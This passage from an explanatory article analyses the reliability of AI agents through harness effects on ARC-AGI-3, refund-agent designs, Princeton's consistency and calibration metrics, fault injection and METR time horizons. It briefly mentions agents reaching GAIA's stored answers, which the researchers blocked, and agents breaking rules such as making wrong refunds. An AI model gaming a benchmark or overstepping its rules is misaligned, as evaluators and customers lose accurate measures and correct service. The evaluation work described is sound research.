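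The clearest recent evidence of how much those choices matter comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of turn-based games without instructions. The player has to discover the rules and the goal by acting, and the score depends on how few actions it needs compared with people. In September 2026, ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* reported that GPT-6 Astra scored 62.7% with ARC Prize's Standard harness and 99.9% with its Provider Adapter harness.

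The Standard harness is the same for every company's models and lets a model carry forward any notes it writes. The Provider Adapter uses features that a model's developer designed for that model. For Astra, it keeps the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condenses conversations that grow too long (compaction).

The two headline scores also differ in reasoning effort, a setting that controls how much the model reasons before it acts. The 62.7% comes from the "max" setting and the 99.9% from "high". Comparing the harnesses at equal effort gives a fairer picture:

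| Reasoning effort | Standard harness | Provider Adapter harness | Difference in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Max | 62.7% | 98.6% | 35.9 |
| High | 54.8% | 99.9% | 45.1 |
| Medium | 38.6% | 98.4% | 59.8 |
| Low | 17.5% | 98.0% | 80.5 |
| None | 35.2% | 96.7% | 61.5 |

Changing the effort level moves the score by as much as 45 points with the Standard harness, but hardly affects it with the Provider Adapter. The Provider Adapter also gave better results for less money. At maximum effort, the test cost about $17,300 with the Provider Adapter and $26,100 with the Standard harness.

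An earlier investigation, OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026), suggests why. It examined the low scores of a previous model, GPT-5.6 Sol. The official harness discarded the model's private reasoning after every action, so the model had to work out the game again each turn from a record of its moves and some brief notes. The harness also dropped the oldest messages once the history passed 175,000 characters. When OpenAI kept the reasoning and condensed the history instead, the score on the public games rose from 13.3% to 38.3%. OpenAI has an obvious interest in the higher score, but ARC Prize's own figures for Astra also support this finding.

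According to ARC Prize, the Standard harness compares models under identical, minimal conditions, while the Provider Adapter measures what a model can do with the memory features its developer built for it. Comparing a score from one with a score from the other is meaningless. TNW's *OpenAI’s AGI number came from a harness, not the model* reports that many people, including TNW in its own coverage, compared Astra's 99.9% with GPT-5.6 Sol's 7.8%, which came from the Standard harness. Astra scored 62.7% on that harness.

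The score therefore depends on both the model and the harness, which bears on the claim that a capable model can manage on its own. With the Standard harness, Astra invented a compact notation for objects, rules and plans and used it in its notes. This was impressive self-management, but Astra still did far worse than with a harness that preserved its reasoning.

The gap may be this large only in games where a player has to accumulate knowledge over hundreds of moves. A refund that takes five calls leaves a harness much less information to keep track of. Results from other tasks vary. On SWE-bench Pro, a set of programming tasks, Claude Opus 4.5 scored 45.9% with a standard harness and 55.4% with Anthropic's Claude Code. In a position paper, Zhang and colleagues compare this 9.5-point gap with the 4.9 points separating six leading models on the standard harness, and take it as a sign that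 harnesses often matter more than models. But the comparison includes only leading models, whose scores were bound to be close.

*Beyond Final Scores* (2026) found much smaller effects on AI research and development tasks. It compared three models, each in a shared harness, its developer's own harness and an open-source one. Changing the harness moved the best score from three runs by at most 0.035 for any model, and the models stayed in the same order. The average of three runs changed slightly more, by up to 0.055 for Kimi-K2.7-Code. The paper concludes that the harness mainly affects stability from run to run. If that is right, changing the harness could make an agent more reliable with almost no effect on its best performance, but the difference between 0.035 and 0.055 is weak evidence for that conclusion.

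### Four versions of the refund agent

The airline could put the same model into any of four designs, and they differ in how far they meet the engineering definition.

The simplest loop with tools is a bare loop, whose harness keeps the context only in memory. Its function is stated in the prompt. It has no defined response to failure, including getting stuck. If the harness is still running after an error, it passes the error to the model as more text. *Failure Modes in LLM Systems* (Vinay, 2025) describes applications that repeat a step until they time out because they have no built-in signal of failure.

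Adding limits and a durable record changes this without changing how the model works. Suppose the harness allows 20 model calls, caps refunds at $500 and restricts the tools to the booking in question. It also writes each tool call to permanent storage before executing it, and the result afterwards. If the server crashes during a refund, the restarted harness finds a call with no result and passes the case to staff. Preventing a second payment requires further measures in the refund tool. *When Agents Fail* defines a harness as six interfaces, one of which keeps records and another of which enforces permissions and budgets. By that definition, a bare loop is a harness with those two interfaces nearly empty.

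Avižienis and colleagues call a system fail-halt if its failures, to an acceptable extent, consist only of stopping. The limits and the record bring the agent closer to being fail-halt, but only for faults the engineers anticipated. The model can still refund a wrong amount below $500.

In a fixed workflow, code looks up the booking and the model sorts the customer's message into one of three classes: the airline cancelled, the customer cancelled, or something else. If the airline cancelled, code reads the refund amount from the booking and pays it, and the model then writes to the customer. Messages in the "something else" class go to staff, and these would probably include a request to refund one passenger and rebook the other. An engineer could draw this design as a complete statechart. The model can no longer choose the refund amount, though it can still misclassify a message or tell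 the customer something false. Reid and colleagues wouldn't call this workflow an agent, because it has no loop in which the model adapts its approach to the results.

The last design returns to the loop but makes every refund wait for an employee. The model requests `issue_refund(K7M2QX, 312)`, the harness pauses, and the employee approves or rejects exactly that call. Whether a bad proposal counts as a failure depends on which side of the system boundary the employee is on. If she is outside it, the agent's service is to propose refunds, and a bad proposal is a failure even if she catches it. If she is inside, a bad proposal is only an error, and a failure occurs when the wrong payment goes out. A correct refund that waits all weekend for her approval is then also a failure, since Avižienis and colleagues count late service as incorrect service. Approval covers only the calls that the airline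 routes through it, so the agent could still tell the customer that the money is on its way before anyone has approved the refund.

Two mishaps show the differences. In one, the payment company doesn't answer. In the other, the model swaps two digits and asks for $321.

| Version | Who or what picks the next step | Payment company doesn't answer | Model writes $321 for $312 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Bare loop | The model | The model decides what to do | The airline pays $321 |
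| Loop with limits and a record | The model, within limits | The harness stops and alerts staff, if programmed to | The airline pays $321, and the record shows it |
| Fixed workflow | Code | Code checks the payment record, then alerts staff | Cannot affect the payment, because code copies the amount |
| Loop with approval | The model, then an employee for refunds | The model decides, unless the harness has a rule | The airline pays $321 only if the employee misses it |

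For refunds, the bare loop is a system only in the thin sense. The workflow meets the engineering definition most fully, and the other two designs meet it for the faults and actions their designers covered. Meeting the definition doesn't make a design reliable. A perfectly specified workflow will fail often if its model misclassifies one message in five, and a bare loop with an excellent model might do better on the same requests. With a specification, the airline knows what to count and what should happen next.

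### Building a reliable whole from unreliable parts

None of these designs needs a model that never makes mistakes. The mathematician John von Neumann showed in 1956 that a machine can be dependable even if every component in it sometimes gives the wrong output. One of his methods is to run three copies of a calculation and take a majority vote. If each copy is wrong with probability p, independently of the others, the majority is wrong with probability:

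```
3p² − 2p³
```

With p at 10%, this gives 2.8%. But the device that counts the votes is also a component, and it too can fail. If it reverses the result with probability ε, the chance of a wrong output becomes:

```
ε + (1 − 2ε)(3p² − 2p³)
```

Suppose the voting device fails 1% of the time (ε = 1%) and each round takes its votes from three separate copies of the round before. An initial error rate of 10% then falls to 3.7% after one round, 1.4% after two and 1.1% after three, and settles at about 1.03%, just above ε. Without the votes, errors would build up from stage to stage. The method works as long as ε is below one in six. With many more copies and sufficiently dependable components, von Neumann could make the chance of a wrong final result as small as he liked.

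The airline could use voting, a workflow pattern in *Building effective agents* in which several model calls attempt the same task. Three calls could each calculate the refund, and the harness would issue a single refund if at least two agreed on the amount. Voting works better for an amount or a yes-or-no decision than for a message to a customer, because two good messages rarely match word for word.

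Von Neumann's components failed independently, but three calls to one model share their training, prompt, policy text and booking lookup result. If the lookup returns an out-of-date fare, all three will probably agree on the same wrong refund. Avižienis and colleagues call errors that one fault causes in several components "multiple related errors". Suppose each call is wrong 10% of the time, and half of those times all three are wrong in the same way. Voting then cuts the error rate only to about 5.8%, and adding more calls cannot bring it below 5%.

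Agents A and B are the extreme cases. Agent B succeeds 60% of the time on every task, and a majority vote over three runs raises that to 64.8%. Voting does nothing for agent A, which fails on the same 40% of tasks every time. Voting removes some of the variation between runs but does not correct an agent's consistent mistakes.

A check helps most if it fails for different reasons than the model does. Using a second company's model removes some shared errors, but not those caused by a bad lookup or an ambiguous policy. Code that compares the refund with the amount in the booking doesn't rely on a prompt, but it still depends on the booking being right. The employee who approves refunds uses her own judgement, but if she sees only the agent's summary, a mistake in it will mislead her too. She is a more independent check if the harness shows her the original booking and policy.

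## Measuring consistency, robustness, predictability and severity

Once an airline has defined a correct refund, it can count its agent's failures, but two agents with the same failure rate can still behave differently. One may fail the same tasks every time, while the other fails different tasks from one run to the next. They may also differ in whether a typing mistake causes errors, whether they report being unsure, and whether their typical failure is a clumsy message or a payment to a stranger.

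Rabanser and colleagues tried to measure these differences separately. They took four dimensions from industries such as aviation and nuclear power: consistency, robustness, predictability and safety. Their definition of safety covers only how often an agent breaks its rules and how severe the harm is, and it leaves out deliberate attacks.

### Fifteen models and twelve metrics

The team tested 15 models from OpenAI, Google and Anthropic, released between March 2024 and May 2026, on two benchmarks. The first consists of 26 of *τ-bench*'s 50 airline tasks, because an earlier audit had found grading errors in the other 24. The second is GAIA, a set of 165 questions that an agent answers by browsing the web, reading files and running code. Before the final runs, the team blocked several ways agents could reach GAIA's stored answers. Within each benchmark, all models used the same harness.

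Every agent attempted every task five times. The team set the temperature to zero where the model allowed it, so most of the differences between runs came from sources such as server load. The team then repeated the tasks under three kinds of change.

| Change | What the researchers did | What the refund agent might face |
|---|---|---|
| Prompt | Had GPT-4o rewrite each request five times in the style of a hurried person | "flight got cancelled, K7M2QX, can i get my money back pls" |
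| Environment | Renamed and reformatted the data that tools accept and return | `flight_number` becomes `flightNumber`, and 14:00:00 becomes 2:00 PM |
| Fault | Made tool calls fail with a probability of 0.2 | The booking lookup times out |

After each task, the harness prompted the agent to rate its confidence from 0 to 100. GPT-4o then checked the record of the run for broken rules. The team used all this data to calculate 12 metrics, each scored from 0 to 1, where higher is better. Princeton University's *AI Agent Reliability Tracker* lists the results for all 15 agents, but the text of its table omits the models' names.

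| Dimension | Metric | What a score of 1 means | Range across agents |
|---|---|---|---|
| Consistency | Outcome | Each task always succeeds or always fails | 0.55–0.87 |
| Consistency | Mix of actions | Every run uses the same kinds of action in the same proportions | 0.77–0.90 |
| Consistency | Order of actions | Every run takes the same actions in the same order | 0.58–0.78 |
| Consistency | Resources | Every run of a task uses the same money, time and calls | 0.68–0.81 |
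| Robustness | Fault | Failing tools don't lower accuracy | 0.81–1.00 |
| Robustness | Environment | New names and formats don't lower accuracy | 0.82–1.00 |
| Robustness | Prompt | Rewording doesn't lower accuracy | 0.76–0.96 |
| Predictability | Calibration | Stated confidence matches the success rate | 0.36–0.93 |
| Predictability | Discrimination | Every success had higher confidence than every failure | 0.54–0.75 |
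| Predictability | Brier score | The agent was certain of every success and of every failure | 0.43–0.84 |
| Safety | Compliance | No task involves a broken rule | 0.67–0.99 |
| Safety | Harm | Broken rules do no harm | 0.39–0.88 |

### Consistency of outcomes

If an agent succeeds in a share p of its runs on a task, its outcome consistency on that task is:

```
(2p − 1)²
```

With five runs, a task scores 1 if all the runs agree, 0.36 if four agree and 0.04 if only three do. The benchmark score is the average over tasks. Agent A scores 1, because its result on any given task never changes. Agent B, which has a 60% chance of success on every task, has a true consistency of 0.04, but five runs would give it about 0.23 on average, because a few runs often agree by luck. Even an agent with a 50% chance on every task would average 0.20, so scores based on five runs make agents look somewhat more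 consistent than they are.

The formula replaces an earlier version that gave 0 to every task whose runs disagreed at all, so four successes out of five counted as no more consistent than three. According to Princeton University, four readers of the preprint noticed this independently. The earlier version divided the variance of the five results by the largest variance possible at the task's own success rate. But it calculated the variance of the results with the formula for estimating a population's variance from a sample, which for five runs gives a value 1.25 times too large for this purpose. The ratio was therefore 1.25 on every mixed task, and the score was 1 − 1.25 = −0.25, which the software raised to 0.

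The corrected version takes the variance actually observed, p(1 − p), and divides it by 0.25, which is the largest variance any pass-or-fail task can have:

```
1 − p(1 − p) / 0.25 = (2p − 1)²
```

Princeton describes the fix as a change of variance formula, but the new divisor matters just as much. With the old divisor, p(1 − p) would be divided by itself, so every mixed task would still score 0.

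Outcome consistency doesn't measure whether the outcome is good. The least accurate agent in the tracker completes 16.7% of its tasks but has the fifth-highest outcome consistency, 0.80, presumably because it fails most tasks every time. Rabanser and colleagues also found that smaller models were often at least as consistent as larger ones. They suggest that larger models can solve a task in more ways, so their runs can differ more. This is plausible, but they didn't test it.

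On GAIA, which sorts its questions into three levels of difficulty, agents' consistency usually rose or fell steadily as the questions got harder. One might have expected it to be lowest at the middle level, with agents always passing the easy questions and always failing the hard ones.

### Consistency of actions

Two of the metrics compare the paths that runs take. One compares the proportions of each kind of action between runs, using Jensen–Shannon divergence. The other compares the order of actions by counting the insertions, deletions and substitutions needed to turn one run's list of actions into another's, then dividing by the length of the longer list. Suppose the refund agent looks up the booking before reading the policy in one run and does the reverse in the next. The mix of actions scores 1 because it is identical, but the order scores 0.5 because two of the four actions have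 to change.

All 15 agents score between 0.09 and 0.19 higher for the mix of actions than for their order. Rabanser and colleagues call this pattern "what but not when". They conclude that agents reliably choose the same kinds of action but vary in when they take them, and they see this as a weakness in planning.

The gap between the mix and order scores is weaker evidence of reordering than it seems, because extra or repeated calls can produce a gap of the size Princeton found even when the agent does everything in the same order. For example, if a second run looks up the booking twice but is otherwise identical to the first, the order score falls to 0.80, while the mix score stays at about 0.98.

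The resource metric uses the standard deviation of each resource divided by its mean. An agent whose resource use typically varies by 20% of the average scores about 0.82. Scores in the tracker range from 0.68 to 0.81, which corresponds to variation of about 39% to 21%. Scores were lowest on GAIA, where the number of pages an agent reads can vary widely between runs.

*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?*, the 2026 study of repeated tool-calling runs, found a much steadier order of tool calls. It tested six models on 19 tasks, such as finding a contact or scheduling a meeting. Each model attempted each task ten times at a temperature of 1.0, for a total of 1,140 runs, and the simulated tools always gave the same reply to the same call. The order of tool names had an average similarity of 0.87 on the same kind of scale as Princeton's order metric. The arguments passed to the tools had an average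 similarity of only 0.69.

The two studies' results probably differ because they used different tasks. Even the hard tasks in the 2026 study took only about three tool calls on average, which leaves few possible orders for the calls. A GAIA question can take many more steps, each of which depends on what the agent has just read. In the 2026 study, 60% of the divergences between runs began within the first two steps, but this finding is less useful than it seems because many of the tasks had only two or three steps.

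*How Consistent Are LLM Agents?* also tested whether consistency goes with correctness. When a model's tool order had a similarity of at least 0.90 on a task, 90.2% of the runs were correct, compared with 61.2% of other runs. Inconsistent tool order could therefore be a useful warning sign, because an airline could monitor it without knowing the right answer to each request. But easy tasks may simply produce both consistent tool use and correct results. Vague requests reduced consistency. Argument similarity was 0.52 on deliberately ambiguous tasks and 0.72 on the others, a bigger difference than changing the model made.

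Differences in arguments didn't predict correctness, and the study describes them as benign. That is reasonable for a search phrase or the wording of an email, but not for a refund, where sending $321 instead of $312 is an error even though only one argument differs.

### Rewording a request

Princeton's three robustness metrics all use the same ratio:

```
robustness = min(accuracy under the change / normal accuracy, 1)
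```

An agent whose accuracy falls from 80% to 72% scores 0.9, and so does one that falls from 30% to 27%. The ratio adjusts for starting accuracy so that strong and weak agents can be compared, but it misses changes that cancel out. An agent still scores 1 if rewording makes it fail three tasks it used to pass and pass three it used to fail.

Most agents score close to 1 for robustness to faults and changes of format. Scores for rewording vary more, from 0.76 to 0.96. Rabanser and colleagues find it odd that agents handle software faults well but do worse when a request is paraphrased. Rewording hurt performance mostly on GAIA. They suggest that an agent that misreads a request in the simulated airline still takes one of a few valid actions, whereas misreading an open web question can lead it to run a different search and build each later step on the mistake.

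A smaller study, *ReliabilityBench* (Gupta, 2025), found a drop of similar size. It tested each agent under every combination of repetition, changes to the request and tool faults. Its 20 tasks covered scheduling, travel, customer support and online shopping. Gemini 2.0 Flash and GPT-4o ran each task twice in every condition, for 1,280 runs. Code checked the final state of each simulated database.

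Gemini's success rate fell from 96.9% to 88.1% as the changes to the request became heavier. The ratio of the two rates is 0.91, well inside Princeton's range. But the heavier changes went beyond rewording by adding irrelevant details and having the user correct himself partway through.

Gupta also compared kinds of fault and found that agents succeeded in 98.75% of runs when tools timed out and in 93.75% when a service refused calls because it had received too many (rate limiting). Each kind of fault was tested in only 80 runs, so the difference is between one failure and five, which is too small to show much about which fault is worse. Gupta also advises expecting 70–80% in production from an agent that scores 90% on a benchmark, but this doesn't follow from these data because none of the runs were in production.

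The agents ran the loop in one of two ways. ReAct alternates reasoning with actions, while Reflexion adds a step in which the model reviews its failures. Agents using ReAct recovered from 38 of 47 faults, and those using Reflexion recovered from 35 of 52. These samples are also small, but they do not support the idea that more self-review makes an agent better at handling broken tools.

### Why injected faults matter in one study and hardly at all in another

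Princeton's near-perfect fault scores seem to conflict with a larger experiment. *Claw-Eval* (Ye, Liu and colleagues, 2026) tested 14 models on a benchmark of 300 tasks, with three runs per task. Its fault experiment used three models and the 161 tasks that involve ordinary office work with services such as email, calendars and customer records. Each call to a service failed with a set probability, raised in steps from 0 to 0.6. A failing call either returned an error or took two to four seconds longer than usual.

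Pass@3, the share of tasks that an agent completed at least once in three runs, barely changed. Pass^3, the share it completed all three times, fell by as much as 24 percentage points. Claude Opus 4.6 was the most robust. Between no faults and the highest fault rate, its pass@3 fell from about 81% to about 77%, and its pass^3 fell from about 71% to 56.5%.

Arithmetic explains part of this pattern. If faults cut the chance of success on a task from 95% to 80%, pass@3 falls only from 99.99% to 99.2%, while pass^3 falls from 86% to 51%. Princeton's fault robustness ratio would be 0.84, because it compares average accuracy. So an agent's pass^3 can fall sharply while its fault robustness drops only moderately.

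The dose also differed enormously. Princeton's software triggered a fault on 20% of calls, but in the published pseudocode it then retried the call itself up to three times, with chances of recovery of 30%, 50% and 70%. The agent would see a fault only if all three retries failed:

```
0.2 × 0.7 × 0.5 × 0.3 = 0.021
```

That is about 2% of calls. On a refund that takes four tool calls, the agent would encounter at least one fault in about 8% of runs. With the error rates in Ye and colleagues' experiment, it would receive at least one error message in about 45% of runs at the 0.2 setting and 89% at the 0.6 setting. Princeton's scores show that agents cope when faults are rare and other software has already handled most of them. This is a mild test, but a realistic one, because a good production harness would retry in the same way, at least for calls that are safe to repeat.

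Claw-Eval's scoring probably adds to the drop. Task completion makes up 80% of a run's score and recovery from faults makes up 20%, and a run needs 0.75 to pass. When no fault occurs, the agent gets the 20% automatically and needs a completion score of only 0.69 to pass. If a fault occurs and the agent never gets that tool to work, it needs a completion score of 0.94. An agent can therefore complete the same amount of a task in two runs and fail only the one with a fault. This is defensible as a definition of robustness, but it means that not all of the lost points reflect unfinished tasks.

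Neither experiment covers faults that a retry can't fix. Ye and colleagues wrote some of these into individual tasks. In one, an email asks the agent to notify "Manager Zhang" about a budget review, but the contact list contains three people called Zhang, so the agent should ask which one. Only three of the 14 models passed all three runs, and nine scored zero every time. An airline's agent would face the same problem if two passengers on a flight had the same surname. In another task, the to-do list and the calendar contradict each other, and no model passed any run. No tool fails in these cases, so the agent gets no error message.

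### Whether an agent's confidence is worth anything

An airline could tolerate a fair number of wrong refunds if the agent flagged them. Calibration and discrimination measure two different properties the airline would need from the agent.

Calibration compares stated confidence with success. The evaluator sorts the runs into groups with similar confidence, takes the difference between average confidence and the success rate in each group, and averages these differences, giving larger groups more weight. The result is the calibration error:

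```
calibration error = Σ (runs in group / all runs) × |success rate − average confidence|
calibration score = 1 − calibration error
```

Discrimination measures whether confidence separates successes from failures. It is the share of all pairs of one success and one failure in which the success had the higher confidence. Random numbers would score 0.5. The Brier score combines both properties by penalising the squared distance between each stated confidence c and the result y, which is 1 for success and 0 for failure:

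```
Brier score = 1 − average of (c − y)²
```

(Brier scores usually omit the "1 −", which Princeton adds so that higher is better.) Suppose three agents each get 80% of refunds right:

| Stated confidence | Calibration | Discrimination | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Always 100% | 0.80 | 0.50 | 0.80 |
| Always 80% | 1.00 | 0.50 | 0.84 |
| 90% when right, 20% when wrong | 0.88 | 1.00 | 0.98 |

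The second agent is perfectly calibrated, but its confidence scores don't help staff decide which refunds to check. Staff could catch all of the third agent's errors by reviewing the refunds where it reports low confidence, even though it is slightly miscalibrated.

Rabanser and colleagues found that recent models resemble the second agent more than the third. These models can estimate roughly how often they succeed, but they are worse at predicting which tasks they will fail. Calibration has clearly improved, especially in Claude models. Discrimination has improved on the airline tasks but stagnated on GAIA, and it has worsened in some recent models.

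Despite the improvement on the airline tasks, most models were still badly overconfident there. The team also checked whether discarding the least confident runs raises accuracy. For most models on the airline tasks, this worked no better than discarding runs at random, and only Claude Opus 4.5 and 4.7 did modestly better. In the tracker, the agent with the highest accuracy, 80.0%, has a discrimination score of 0.54, which ties for the lowest. If an airline had staff review the refunds that agent was least confident about, they would catch few more errors than by reviewing refunds at random.

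A reviewer of the preprint on PREreview, a site for public reviews of research, objects to asking models for their confidence because models rate themselves poorly and the wording of the question can change the answer. Rabanser and colleagues reply that most users have no alternative. Providers of leading models don't expose the models' internal probabilities, and training a separate predictor takes labelled data. Timing is a more practical problem. Princeton's harness asks only after the task is over, when the $312 has already left the airline's account. To use confidence to stop a payment, an airline would have to ask before the refund call, and these results don't show how well agents would answer then.

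### How bad the failures are

Compliance is the share of tasks in which the agent breaks no rule. For the airline, the rules cover unauthorised changes to bookings, wrong amounts, skipped identity checks and giving in to customers who press for exceptions. Harm looks only at tasks with a violation and assigns the worst one a weight of 0.25, 0.5 or 1. Princeton multiplies the two parts to get a risk:

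```
risk = share of tasks with a violation × average severity of those violations
safety = 1 − risk
```

Recent models break far fewer rules than older ones, and the best agent in the tracker complies in 99% of tasks. Wrong charges and refunds were the most common violation, which is especially relevant to the refund agent.

Rabanser and colleagues describe most violations as low to moderate in severity, but on the tracker, ten of the 15 agents have a harm score of 0.50 or lower, which means their average violation has at least the middle weight of 0.5. The judge's instructions describe exposing personal data as "high" severity, with a score of 6 to 8 out of 10, but the metric gives every score in that range the middle weight. The best agents' harm scores are based on very few violations, so they could easily change.

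The overall reliability score excludes safety because an average would hide rare disasters. The safety score can hide them too, because it multiplies the rate of violations by their average severity. An agent that commits the worst kind of violation in 2% of tasks has a risk of 0.02, and so does one that commits the mildest kind in 8%. An airline would much rather have the second agent, so it needs to know the number of severe violations as well as the risk.

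Everything in this dimension also depends on GPT-4o as judge, a model older than most of those it judged. The PREreview reviewer points out that someone would first have to show that the judge is reliable. Ye and colleagues tested a different judge, Gemini 3 Flash. They gave it the full record of each run and the source code of their grader, then compared its verdicts with those of code that checked the agents' actions against a list of forbidden ones. The judge missed 12 of 27 violations. When it was also given the services' own logs, it missed the same 12 and raised two false alarms. Two human annotators, who didn't know which method had flagged which case, agreed with the code's verdict on all 12.

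This test favours code, which is well suited to checking an action against a list. Code can't use a list to determine whether an agent gave in to an emotional appeal, but it can largely check two of Princeton's airline rules, on correct amounts and identity checks, against records. A model-based judge that misses such violations would make every agent look safer than it is, so the compliance scores may be too high.

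### Has reliability really improved so little?

The main claim of Rabanser and colleagues is that two years of large gains in accuracy brought only small gains in reliability. Their overall score averages consistency, predictability and robustness with equal weight. Consistency is itself an average of outcomes, actions and resources, robustness averages its three ratios, and predictability is the Brier score. Five of the 15 agents in Princeton University's tracker show how the parts behave:

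| Accuracy | Consistency | Predictability | Robustness | Overall reliability |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 80.0% | 0.77 | 0.81 | 0.97 | 0.85 |
| 74.6% | 0.82 | 0.84 | 0.94 | 0.87 |
| 50.3% | 0.70 | 0.71 | 0.99 | 0.80 |
| 27.6% | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.93 | 0.76 |
| 16.7% | 0.72 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.69 |

Across all 15 agents, accuracy ranges from 16.7% to 80.0% and overall reliability from 0.69 to 0.87. These ranges aren't directly comparable, because robustness makes up a third of the reliability score and most agents already had little room to improve on it. The distance from a perfect reliability score shrinks by more than half, from 0.31 to 0.13.

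The two also rise together closely, with a correlation of 0.92, where 1 would be a perfect straight line. This seems to contradict the idea that reliability is a separate property that doesn't come with capability.

However, most of the link comes from the Brier score, which depends on accuracy by construction. An agent that always reports complete certainty has a Brier score equal to its accuracy. If its accuracy rises from 17% to 80%, so does its "predictability", even though it is no better at predicting its own failures. This component accounts for about three-quarters of the rise in overall reliability with accuracy. Consistency ranges from 0.69 to 0.84, and its correlation with accuracy is only 0.54.

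A simple comparison shows how little self-knowledge the Brier scores contain. An agent with accuracy a that always stated a as its confidence would score:

```
1 − a(1 − a)
```

Only three of the 15 agents beat this figure. The other 12 would have done better by repeating their own average every time. (The comparison is approximate, since the tracker combines two benchmarks.)

The headline claim of slow progress in reliability is too broad. Overall reliability as Princeton defines it has risen substantially with accuracy, mostly because the measure partly includes accuracy. Slow progress is much better supported for consistency and discrimination, the two properties that an airline can't infer from the success rate. Princeton also reports that on GAIA, two of the newest models, GPT-5.5 and Claude Opus 4.7, are more accurate than their predecessors but no more reliable overall.

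The equal weights are also a choice, as the team acknowledges. The PREreview reviewer wanted guidance on setting them for different uses, and asked whether some of the 12 metrics measure the same thing. These choices can change which agent looks better. On consistency alone, the agent with 27.6% accuracy scores 0.76, while one with 71.1% accuracy scores 0.72. An airline that cares about correct refunds but not the order of lookups could drop the two action metrics. A single ranking doesn't show these decisions, so the separate scores are more useful than the total.

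Other limits apply to all the results. On the airline benchmark, one task is worth almost four percentage points of accuracy, so small differences between agents mean little. Running at temperature zero may make agents look more consistent than they are in normal use. Each benchmark used a single harness, so the scores describe only how each model performs in that harness. Even one setting can change the scores substantially. In Ye and colleagues' harness, raising reasoning effort from low to high increased Gemini 3.1 Pro's pass^3 from 32.3% to 55.9% but changed GPT-5.4's by less than four points.

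Claw-Eval offers a separate test of the headline, because it doesn't use the Brier score. Ye and colleagues ran three newer models on the same 161 office tasks, without faults, and compared each with an earlier model from the same company:

| Models compared | Pass@3, earlier → newer | Pass^3, earlier → newer |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 4.6 → Opus 4.8 | 80.8% → 91.3% | 70.8% → 75.2% |
| GLM 5 Turbo → GLM 5.2 | 73.9% → 83.2% | 57.1% → 65.8% |
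| GPT-5.4 → GPT-5.6 Sol | 75.8% → 84.3% | 60.2% → 62.9% |

Every newer model improved on both measures, and each gained more in pass@3 than in pass^3. The two gains are almost equal for GLM, and GPT's gain in pass^3 is only about four tasks, so the evidence is suggestive at best, though it fits Princeton's narrower finding. Claude Opus 4.8 completed 91.3% of the tasks at least once and 75.2% every time, which leaves about one task in six that it can do, but not reliably.

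## How errors accumulate over long tasks

An agent may complete a task on one run and fail it on the next partly because most tasks take many steps, and each step is another chance to go wrong. In the simplest model, the agent gets each step right with probability p, its errors are independent, and a single error ruins the task. Its chance of completing all n steps is then:

```
p^n
```

This is the formula for pass^k, with steps in place of repeated runs. Error rates that hardly matter on a short task can ruin a long one:

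| Success rate per step | 5 steps | 20 steps | 100 steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 59.0% | 12.2% | 0.003% |
| 99% | 95.1% | 81.8% | 36.6% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98.0% | 90.5% |

The refund on booking K7M2QX takes five model calls, so an agent that gets 99% of steps right completes about 95% of such refunds. On a task that takes 100 steps, such as rebooking a tour group, the same agent succeeds only 36.6% of the time. To succeed 90% of the time, it would have to cut its errors from 1 step in 100 to about 1 in 950.

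### Repair, and errors that cause more errors

The simple model underestimates how often an agent that can correct its mistakes will finish a long task. If the agent, or a check in the harness, repairs 80% of errors before they do any damage, the share of steps that end in an unrepaired error falls from 1% to 0.2%, and the chance of completing 100 steps rises from 36.6% to 81.9%. Making the model's errors five times rarer would have the same effect.

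But an error can also make later ones more likely. In a reactive loop, a wrong figure or an abandoned search stays in the context, and the model conditions on it in every later call. Suppose the first error raises the error rate for the rest of the run from 1% to 5%, even if the agent repairs it. The agent still repairs 80% of errors, so 1% of the later steps end in an unrepaired one. The chance of completing 100 steps has two parts:

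```
no errors at all:               0.99^100              = 36.6%
errors, but all repaired:       100 × 0.008 × 0.99^99 = 29.6%
total:                                                  66.2%
```

In this example, the after-effects of errors cancel about a third of the benefit of repair.

*Beyond the Leaderboard* (Albayaydh, Zhao and Flechais, 2026) reviewed 27 papers on how agents fail. In one, web agents completed 40–50% of short tasks but under 10% when the same tasks came within a long history, even though the context still contained the information they needed. The agents mostly lost track of the goal and got stuck in loops. In another study, coding agents in long conversations reread files and repeated tool calls that had already failed.

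### METR's time horizon

The number of steps is an awkward measure of task length, because one agent may do in a single tool call what another does in ten. METR, a non-profit research organisation, instead measures a task by the time a skilled person would need to complete it. It reports each agent's time horizon, which is the task length at which the agent succeeds at a given rate, for success rates of 50% and 80%.

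METR's tasks mostly involve programming, machine learning and cybersecurity. They range from questions that take a person seconds to projects that take more than 20 hours. One task, described in the newsletter Understanding AI, is to make a slow Python program run faster. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Nguyen and Fithian, 2026) reports that METR typically times about four attempts by software engineers at each task and takes the geometric mean of the times for the successful attempts. For 29% of its 228 tasks, METR had no usable times and relied on an expert's estimate.

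A two-hour horizon therefore describes how difficult the tasks are, not how long the agent works. Agents are usually several times faster than people on tasks they complete.

METR runs each agent several times on every task, then fits a curve that relates success to task length. In a note on its modelling choices, METR (2026) gives a formula equivalent to:

```
success rate at length t = 1 / (1 + (t / h)^β)
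```

Here h is the 50% horizon and β sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. The 80% horizon comes from the same curve:

```
80% horizon = h × (1/4)^(1/β)
```

METR calculates the 80% horizon from the same fitted curve as the 50% horizon, rather than from a separate test. For Claude Opus 4.6, the 50% horizon was 11 hours 59 minutes and the 80% horizon was about 1 hour 10 minutes, which implies that the curve's slope, β, was about 0.6.

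### A half-life for agents

The philosopher Toby Ord proposed a simpler curve. Ord (2025), in *Is there a half-life for the success rates of AI agents?*, assumes that an agent has the same chance of failing in every minute of a task, where the minutes are those a person would need. This is p^n with minutes in place of steps, and it gives each agent a half-life, like a radioactive atom:

```
success rate at length t = (1/2)^(t / h)
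```

Doubling the length of a task squares the success rate. An agent with a one-day horizon, meaning a 50% chance of completing a day's work, has only a 25% chance of completing two days' work. Ord suggested that long tasks might consist of many subtasks that must all succeed, and that agents were not very good at recovering from earlier mistakes.

The model has only one adjustable number, so researchers can test its prediction that the 80% horizon should always be ln(0.8)/ln(0.5), or about 0.322, times the 50% horizon.

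| Agent | 50% horizon | 80% horizon predicted | 80% horizon from METR's curve |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, original tasks | 59 min | 19 min | 15 min |
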